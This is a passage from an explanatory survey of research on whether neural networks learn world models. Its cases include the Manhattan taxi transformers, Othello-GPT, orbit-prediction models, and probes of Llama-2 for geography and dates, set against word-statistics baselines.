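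Richens and colleagues wanted to prove something about what an agent has learned of its real environment. They assume the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of where each action leads are fixed. The agent sees the full state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

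The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability p, and someone wants to find out p just by watching what the agent tries to do. They ask it to push the door 100 times and let it choose between two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. When r is small, a perfect agent bets on "more than r". As r rises, it switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of openings. If it switches at 70, p must be about 0.7. Doing the same for every state and action yields all the transition probabilities, which together make up a model of the environment. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits:

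|estimated p − true p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.092 if it succeeds half as often as a perfect agent. At depth 11, the bound is 0.20 even for a perfect agent. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate transition probabilities. The proof uses only n of the composite goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at all of them.

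The result does not hold for agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent has to pick the best action but doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that even its perfect choices give no information about the probabilities.

They also tested a trained agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but its behaviour still yielded a model with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less capable agents and to agents that see only part of the state.

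The world model in this theorem predicts the effects of actions, as LeCun's definition requires. But whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how well the language model achieves many goals that take several steps, and accurate text prediction does not establish that it can. The theorem also assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, which describes most conversations poorly.

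### A model in behaviour and a model in activations

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a readable model inside the agent. The agent could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues' procedure would extract accurate transition probabilities from this table, although no row contains one. The experimenter gets them by comparing many rows, much as an overly powerful probe can do the computation it is supposed to detect.

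Richens and colleagues are right that an agent's activations must encode the information somehow, because the activations determine its actions. The finding about Othello-GPT is stronger, because researchers could both read and edit the board it stored. The theorem shows that a world model exists in the policy, the agent's complete set of responses. As Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses that model, for example to plan.

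The two kinds of evidence can also disagree in the other direction. A system could contain a world model that a probe would find, but plan badly with it. Its behaviour would then break the theorem's assumptions, and the extraction procedure might miss the model.

### Why a network might find the right variables

A network could encode everything it needs in a form no person would recognise. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, try to explain why this might not happen. They assume that hidden variables generate the data, and define learning a world model as recovering those variables, either exactly or up to a simple transformation.

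Many sets of variables fit the data equally well. Let z₁ be 1 if it is raining and −1 if it isn't, and let z₂ be 1 at weekends and −1 on weekdays. A network could store z₁ and z₂, or it could store z₁ and the product m = z₁z₂, which is 1 on wet weekends and dry weekdays. Since z₂ = z₁m, the second pair contains the same information as the first, so no amount of data could show that it is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues choose between the two pairs of variables by assuming that networks tend to learn simple solutions. They write every function of such variables as a sum of products, and measure its complexity by its degree, the number of variables in the longest product. The question "is it the weekend?" has degree 1 with the first pair of variables and degree 2 with the second. The question "is it a wet weekend or a dry weekday?" has degree 2 with the first pair and degree 1 with the second.

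If a network has only one task, learning a separate representation of the variables never lowers the total complexity. With many tasks it can, because the tasks all use the same representation, and next-token prediction arguably amounts to a large number of tasks. The representation that gives the lowest total complexity depends on how often each kind of task comes up. If all possible tasks are equally likely, every encoding makes some of them simpler and others more complex, and the average complexity is the same for every encoding. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables come up even slightly more often, the simplest solution overall stores exactly those variables, possibly in a different order or with their signs reversed. This theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many tasks.

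Othello-GPT seems to fit this account, although the theorem wasn't designed for it. The network stored pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, which makes the rules for legal moves simpler. The two sets of labels differ by a factor for whose turn it is, just as m differs from z₂ by a factor of z₁. On this view, a network learns the variables that make its tasks simple, which may not be the ones a person would list first.

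The theorem's assumptions are strong. The network must find the solution with the lowest possible degree, whereas real networks only tend towards simple ones. The answer to some of the tasks must be a single hidden variable, though Zhang and colleagues suspect this condition is often unnecessary. What counts as simple also depends on a network's building blocks, and with the wrong ones the simplest solution can mix the variables up. In a small test of this last point, the researchers replaced half of the activation functions in a transformer's feed-forward blocks with linear or quadratic ones. The modified network was better at predicting the motion of objects whose speeds and sizes lay outside its training data.

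For language, the theorem's most troublesome assumption is that the data completely determine the hidden variables. Othello moves determine the board, but the diarist's words never fully determine the diarist's mood. A network could at best recover the right probability for each mood, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

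## Can a model navigate well with a faulty map, or badly with a good one?

The Manhattan taxi models are the best-studied example of models that predict the next token almost perfectly but recover the underlying map less accurately. The two teams that studied them reached different conclusions, but their measurements are largely compatible.

### Learning a city from directions

Vafa and colleagues started from records of New York taxi rides in 2014, which give only the pickup and drop-off points. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, the moves ("N", "NE", "E" and so on) and an end token. It doesn't include the intersections along the way, so the model has to work out where the taxi is, much as Othello-GPT has to work out the board. A state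 is a combination of current intersection and destination, so there are about 21 million states.

They built three sets of routes and trained two sizes of transformer on each, keeping whichever predicted new routes better.

| Training routes | How they were made | Number of routes | Model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route for each real ride | 2.9 million | 89 million weights, 12 layers |
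| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes after random delays on each street, to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |
| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random starting point | 91 million | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |

The models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time for origin-destination pairs not in the training data. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The models did much worse on the compression test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Two of them also did badly at distinguishing different states.

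| Model | Valid next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These scores depend on how improbable a move must be before it counts as disallowed. The table uses a threshold of 1 per cent. At one in 10,000, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on recall, considerably better than at 1 per cent. At one in a million, its compression score was 0.99 but its recall fell to 0.11, because almost any move counts as allowed at that threshold. The shortest-path model had low recall at every threshold.

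### Impossible streets and ruined detours

Vafa and colleagues wrote an algorithm that draws a map from the models' routes, to show what sort of city those routes implied. It keeps the intersections in their real places and uses real streets wherever it can. When a model takes a turn that no real street allows, the algorithm adds the false street that makes as much of the remaining route valid as possible. From 6,400 routes by the random-walk model, it drew a tangle of streets. Some were labelled north-west but headed east, and others would need flyovers.

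The control used correct routes with directions changed at random, as often as the model made errors. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the map drawn from the model's routes, so the model's errors were not just isolated slips in otherwise correct directions. But the control doesn't rule out that the model loses track of the taxi's position and continues as if the taxi were somewhere else. Its later directions would make sense from that other location, and the map-drawing algorithm would have to add nonexistent streets to fit them.

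The models' handling of detours mattered more in practice. As a model generated a route, the experimenters occasionally replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving it enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Model | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
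| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The average shortest-path route has about 39 turns, so if 1 per cent of turns are detours, at most about a third of rides include one. Nearly a third of the shortest-path model's rides failed, so a single unexpected turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the rides in which one occurred. The random-walk model, whose training had included odd turns throughout, was much more robust. Even when the experimenters replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, 51 per cent of its routes were valid.

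### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. When one move in ten was replaced at random, the first version still completed a legal game 97 per cent of the time, but the second did so only 5 per cent of the time. The earlier probes also recovered the board much more accurately from the version trained on random games.

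Random sequences reach situations that purposeful players and drivers avoid, which may force a network to learn more of the rules. The models trained on random sequences also had more training data, which complicates the comparison. But the noisy shortest-path model had about 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model and did no better, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

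They also tested eight general language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 2" and "Bob is two seats away from Carl" each leave the same two arrangements possible, so a consistent reasoner should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer but scored only 0.21 on compression. The highest score in the results table is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 0.40.

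These results are weaker evidence about internal models than the taxi results. The experimenters couldn't see the language models' probabilities, so they asked whether each further statement was possible and let the models reason in writing first. A single inconsistent answer among five statements counted as a failure for that state, and a slip in the written reasoning could have caused it. Newer models have also long since replaced all eight that were tested.

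### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map in the random-walk model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many rides when the taxi was there and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, comparing the activations at layer 18 with these averages identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time.

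The location probe had suggested that the taxi's position could be read from the activations, but the more important test was to edit them. The researchers chose scenes in which the taxi was one move from its destination, then edited the activations at layer 11 to place it at another intersection, where a different move would reach the destination. They subtracted the old intersection's direction in activation space and added the new one's. The model chose the correct move for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 scenes. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of scenes when the researchers used the directions of random intersections instead.

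They also tested whether the model represents streets. They added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the model a move and checked which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The direction that grew most matched the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of the 8,934 streets tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. Probes that predicted the next intersection during ordinary rides were 89.2 per cent accurate, even for starting intersections left out of training.

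The evidence is therefore less complete for streets than for intersections. But a missing street in the first test isn't strong evidence of a gap in the map, because the test feeds the model an artificial, averaged input. A smaller model's score on this test fell in the later stages of training, even as its navigation and the probes' accuracy improved.

The model keeps a running estimate of its position, which it updates from its recent positions. When the researchers erased all the earlier position information from rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current intersection dropped from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they kept just the last six positions, it was 91.7 per cent.

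Choosing a route depends on something else, called a goal compass. In a plane within the activations, an angle indicates the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. Fixing this angle at a chosen direction made the taxi set off that way. With the compass removed, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

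These experiments show that the model uses its record of where it is, but not that it uses the map's overall layout. A linear readout can recover the latitude and longitude of intersections from their directions almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), but Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the model uses this layout. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from the compass. The stricter philosophical standard requires success to depend on the resemblance between the map and the city, and the evidence for that is good but incomplete.

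### How a good map produces an illegal turn

The 4,516 intersection directions overlap heavily. They sit in a space of 1,600 dimensions, but 90 per cent of their variation lies in just 244. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, an arrangement the researchers call affordance packing.

An invented example, in which each intersection's direction has two numbers, shows how the model can make an illegal turn. The taxi is at intersection A, where north and east are legal, and A's direction is (1, 0). Intersection B has the same legal moves and a similar direction, (0.8, 0.6). At intersection C only south and west are legal, and its direction is (0, 1). The model adds A's direction to the residual stream at some strength, called the position signal. Other activity adds interference, which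 in this example changes only the second number. Each intersection's activity is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, with the intersection's direction supplying the weights. Later layers promote the legal moves of the most active intersection.

| Position signal | Interference | A | B | C | Moves promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 1 | north, east |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | north, east |
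| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 3 | south, west |

In the first row, the signal is strong and the interference does no harm. In the second, the model mistakes A for B, but the same moves are legal at both, so the next turn is still legal and the model can use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. In the third, the signal is so weak and the interference so strong that the model mistakes A for C and takes a turn that doesn't exist at A.

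About a quarter of the real model's illegal moves followed this pattern, in which the most active intersection was moderately similar to the true one. In another 29 per cent, the position signal was weaker still and the most active intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. In 24 per cent, the right intersection was the most active, but others still contributed illegal moves to the output. Most of the rest came late in long rides, when a signal to give up and stop was also active. Removing the interference at layer 18 reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

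The position signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. This was true of only 0.1 per cent of moments in ordinary rides, because a typical training ride starts just nine moves from its destination. Vafa and colleagues drew their map using pairs of start and destination that were typically 32 moves apart. On those rides, such moments were only 5.4 per cent of all moments but accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that ended in an illegal move. Repeated detours have a similar effect, since they keep pushing the taxi away from its destination. The strange map therefore largely reflects how the model behaves in situations that were very rare in training.

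### What the compression test measures

A failed compression test might mean that the model didn't recognise that two routes led to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection.

They then took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away, but 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, and illegal moves were about 150 times as frequent at the longer distance. Because the routes stayed the same, they conclude that the test largely measures how difficult the rest of the ride is. This explanation fits the original study's finding that the random-walk model passed every compression test when the continuations were only one token long.

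The test is also very strict. With the farthest destinations, a typical continuation had 85 moves, so 30 continuations contain about 2,500. If disagreements were independent, a rate of one per 1,400 moves would lower the score to 0.17.

The low score is still accurate, since the model does allow different continuations after equivalent routes. But we can't tell from the score whether the map is wrong or the model loses track of its position later.

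The explanation that the model loses track of the taxi's position is also incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Success with frequent adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent, but more than a quarter of those rides still failed.

### The models trained on shortest paths

The original failures were worst in the two models trained on shortest paths, and the defence of the random-walk model doesn't apply to them. Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to all three models.

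| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection predicted by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with frequent adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

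The first row differs from the result of the original location probe, which was 91 per cent accurate on the shortest-path model, partly because the methods differ. In a separate comparison on that model, a trained probe read the position with 92 per cent accuracy, while the averaged directions reached 54 per cent. But edits along the probe's directions were less effective at changing the model's next move than edits along the averaged directions. A probe can read the position from the shortest-path model, but the evidence that the model uses a detailed map is weak.

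The shortest-path model navigates well with a faulty map, at least on undisturbed rides, and the random-walk model sometimes navigates badly with a good one. Vafa and colleagues showed that legal turns and a successful location probe don't prove that a model has recovered the city's map, and the internals of the shortest-path models confirm this. Beckmann and colleagues showed that a model that produces inconsistent routes may still have a map.

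They propose that researchers measure a network's separate capacities instead of asking whether it has a world model: representing places, representing the connections between them, keeping track of the current position and choosing a direction. A model can have one of these capacities without another. The shortest-path models can choose a direction without having a good map. In the smaller model, which they followed through training, the exact set of legal moves was readable for 99 per cent of intersections when only 40 per cent could be reliably told apart. Two small random-walk models, trained on about six times as many tokens as the large one, lost track of their position less often, although most measurements didn't show a better map.

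The proposal makes the taxi dispute much easier to state, but researchers must know the domain well enough to name the capacities in advance. In the taxi case, they had the true map of Manhattan for comparison. Anyone who wanted directions from one of these models would still need the behavioural tests, because a good internal map is little help if the model loses track of where it is.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

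Another kind of test examines what a trained network learns next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reason that a network with a model of some domain should easily learn new facts that depend on the domain's state. Their inductive-bias probe measures whether the network's inductive bias, meaning its tendencies when extrapolating from limited data, follows the proposed world model.

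Take a token that moves along a line of five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it from position 1 to position 2. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 sequences labelled according to their final position.
3. Collect its predictions for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

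A network that thinks in terms of positions should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same place, whatever the labels were. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The two scores are

respecting state = chance of equal predictions, given the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − chance of equal predictions, given different states

On both measures, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same design without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not strengthened the network's tendency to generalise by board position.

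The networks tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike. Vafa and colleagues present this as evidence that the networks recover only as much of the board as they need for the next move. The taxi re-analysis complicates that interpretation, because the random-walk model also groups intersections by their legal moves but can still tell nearly all of them apart.

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to many other problems. In their main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

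They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for short formulas found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave another predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

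### Was the law missing, or did the test destroy it?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept the failure and attribute it to how the original researchers encoded the data. Those researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and a transformer starts out with no information about which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that its token embeddings contained only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86. They argue that a network can't calculate a force from distances it represents so poorly.

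They then trained transformers on simpler one-planet systems, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct errors. A network given the previous 100 positions encoded the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two positions encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The networks with the longer history also made better predictions, so accurate prediction alone did not favor Newton's approach.

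The near-perfect score for force is less surprising than it looks. For small time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

and the acceleration is the force per unit of mass. A network that sees only two positions has to produce something close to the last term to predict the third. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and didn't change the represented force to see whether the predicted path changed with it.

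In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test's further training can damage the representations it is supposed to reveal. The new output layer starts with random weights, and the early corrections distort the rest of the network to fit it. They instead kept the network fixed and trained only a linear probe, using the same probe for every time step. They report correlations above 0.90 on systems outside the training range, including for the inverse-square law, compared with about 0.05 for tests that retrain the network.

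When they repeated the orbit experiment, the activations in the deeper layers changed drastically during the further training. The network stopped using quantities that vary along an orbit, such as distance and speed, and relied on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five strange laws contain a mass but no distance. They also found that tests involving further training can make a network's knowledge look better than it is, as well as worse. Such tests gave high accuracy on a supernova simulation that the original network had predicted badly.

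Liu and colleagues found the map of space in the token embeddings too poor to support a force, while Internò and colleagues found the force itself in activations inside the network. The two replies don't fit together easily, but the layers before those activations may already have combined several positions into a better estimate.

Vafa and colleagues showed that learning to predict orbits did not lead this transformer to use Newton's law when they trained it on forces, and the replies don't refute that result. The original network may still have contained information about force, but a successful probe of the network with its weights fixed doesn't show that it uses this information to predict orbits. If Internò and colleagues are right, someone with a few measured forces and a network trained on orbits would do better to fit a linear readout without changing the network's weights.

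## Do models trained on ordinary text represent the world it describes?

Othello-GPT and the taxi and orbit models learned from sequences that recorded every move, turn or position, whereas a language model learns from whatever people chose to write. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that such a model cannot learn what words mean from any amount of text.

They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them:

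M ⊆ E × I

People use the expressions of a language to convey intentions about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn which intentions go with them.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

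The octopus handles small talk well, because little depends on the facts. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen rope or a coconut, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

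It follows almost directly from the story's set-up that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The claim that its replies would eventually fail needs a further premise. Bender and Koller argue that people keep talking about new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when they prompted it with the bear problem.

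Current chatbots give much better advice about bears, so the prediction about replies now looks wrong. But they don't cleanly test the argument, because most were trained on more than text prediction, and many also learned from images. Bender and Koller accept that such additional data could teach a system some meaning.

The main reply is that what people write depends partly on what the world is like. A good enough statistician could therefore work out from text about coconuts that they are hard, grow on trees and are small enough to throw. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, go further and argue that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another, in people as well as in language models. Bender and Koller accept that networks capture similarities between words but consider this a weak reflection of meaning. Part of this dispute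 is about the word "meaning", but experiments can measure how much of the world's structure gets into text, and from there into a model.

### Showing a model which way is north

If a model relates direction words to one another as real directions are related, it should be able to identify south after seeing examples of only north and east. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3. They represented small worlds as text grids of zeros with a single 1, and the prompt gave some of these grids labels, such as "north" for a grid with the 1 at the top. The models then had to label grids for directions missing from the prompt. A similar test used colour names and the numerical codes computers use for colours.

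The models might have seen such grids and codes in training, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. In one rotation, "north" pointed east and every other direction turned with it. This made memorised labels useless but kept the relations between directions. In a third version, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations too. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was correct for a word left out of the prompt.

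| Words | Original | Rotated | Random labels | Guessing among the right kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Eight compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| 367 colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds, so it wasn't just repeating labels from its training data. Its accuracy was low, although the correct compass direction was among its three most likely answers about 60 per cent of the time. The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing. The scoring was also generous, counting "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red".

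These results come from models from 2019 and 2020 and concern the models' answers rather than their activations. They also don't refute the claim about coconuts, because a grid of digits is still text. But they suggest that a model can learn relations from text that match those of a world it has never seen, and that a few examples are then enough to connect the two.

### The layout of colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for such relations inside models. They fitted a linear map from models' vectors for colour words to coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. They scored the map by its selectivity, which is how much more variance it explained with the real colours than with shuffled ones.

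On the linear map, BERT scored up to 0.76 and ELECTRA, a related model, up to 0.78. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.72, as did a simple table of how much more often than chance each colour word appears next to every other word. In a second test, which compared the similarities between pairs of colours, the best correlation was 0.26 for BERT, 0.23 for fastText and 0.17 for the tables. Abdou and colleagues describe the language models as markedly better than the simple ones, but on the linear map most of the structure was already in the word statistics.

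### A map in Llama-2

The best-known evidence comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe for location or date, choosing weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, which limits memorising. The table shows the probes' R² on names not used to train them.

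| Names | Number | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

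Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear probes. But Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a linear probe could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the model stores only yes-or-no facts such as "in France" and "in Japan". A probe for latitude could give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Japan" a weight of 36, and so assign every town the latitude of its country's centre. The geography would then come from the labels the researchers used to train the probe.

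Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on places from all countries but one, then tested them on the missing country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16, where 0.5 is chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the model might also store yes-or-no facts about larger regions. For example, a probe trained without French places could still use whether a place is in Europe to estimate its location.

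They also intervened on single neurons in the 7-billion-weight model. One neuron's activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its activity at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written. Switching off a neuron that tracked location made the model worse at completing phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe".

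So some neurons that carry information about time and place affect what the model writes. But Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test whether moving a city on the supposed map would change the model's statements about its neighbours and distances to match. Researchers had done a similar test on Othello-GPT by changing single discs. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that what they found is part of a causal world model.

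### How much geography is in word counts?

The strongest objection is that word statistics already contain a rough map. In the following table, the counts are invented and give the number of times each word appears in 100 sentences that mention the city. The estimate comes from a linear probe:

latitude = 40 + "snow" − 2 × "humid"

| City | "snow" | "humid" | Estimated latitude | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
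| Oslo | 20 | 0 | 60° N | 60° N |
| Milan | 7 | 1 | 45° N | 45° N |
| Cairo | 1 | 5 | 31° N | 30° N |
| Singapore | 0 | 20 | 0° | 1° N |
| Ushuaia | 20 | 0 | 60° N | 55° S |

The probe does well on the first four cities, although nothing in the counts represents a position on a globe. But it puts Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina, at the same latitude as Oslo. A real table has thousands more columns, and one for "Argentine" would correct the mistake if the probe's training data included other places in Argentina.

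Researchers had derived maps from word statistics long before Llama-2. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this literature but considered the correlations weak and the samples small, and they didn't compare their results with word statistics on their own data.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors, such as GloVe's, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. Static vectors compress a table like the one above into a few hundred numbers per word, and a word's vector is the same in every sentence. He also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector based on the words around links to it, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. The table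 covers the test names for which all these vectors exist.

| What the probe reads | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article's own vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
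| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Llama-2 on dates and Pythia on coordinates, at least by R². They have an advantage because each one is already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Llama-2 still locates places much more precisely than they do.

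A high R² is also weak evidence of a map. Someone who knew only each place's country, and guessed the average position of places there, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though GloVe's hardly correlated at all (0.06 and 0.05). When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every probe did worse than always guessing the average position of the test places. The results for missing countries were probably better because their neighbours were still in the training data.

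One of his analyses is more favourable to the model. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that linearly predicted a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The probe's predictions correlated with the true positions within countries at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to contain some local geography beyond country labels and the information in the static word vectors.

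A map derived from word statistics is still a map. Everything a text-only model knows comes from text, and a geographer could also draw a map from travellers' letters. But the reliance on word statistics matters to whether the map is "learned" in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, which requires that no equally simple readout of the input would give it. A probe on Llama-2's input embeddings, averaged over each name, already scored 0.53 and 0.60. The later layers account for the rise to 0.88.

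Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models, and his comparison can't explain the effects of interventions. He didn't test the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 or any newer model, so larger models may have more detailed maps.

Word associations are hard to remove from an experiment, because a story about grief uses related words even if "grief" never appears. Barenholtz also used stories in which a character feels one of twelve emotions that the writer was not allowed to name. Averaged static vectors still identified the emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

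### Chilling a drink with snow, fire or yesterday

Knowing where Cairo is amounts to knowing a fact. Knowing what can and can't happen is closer to the causal knowledge that Mitchell and LeCun ask for. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested whether models distinguish four kinds of event:

- *probable*, such as chilling a drink using ice
- *improbable*, using snow
- *impossible*, using fire
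- *inconceivable*, using yesterday

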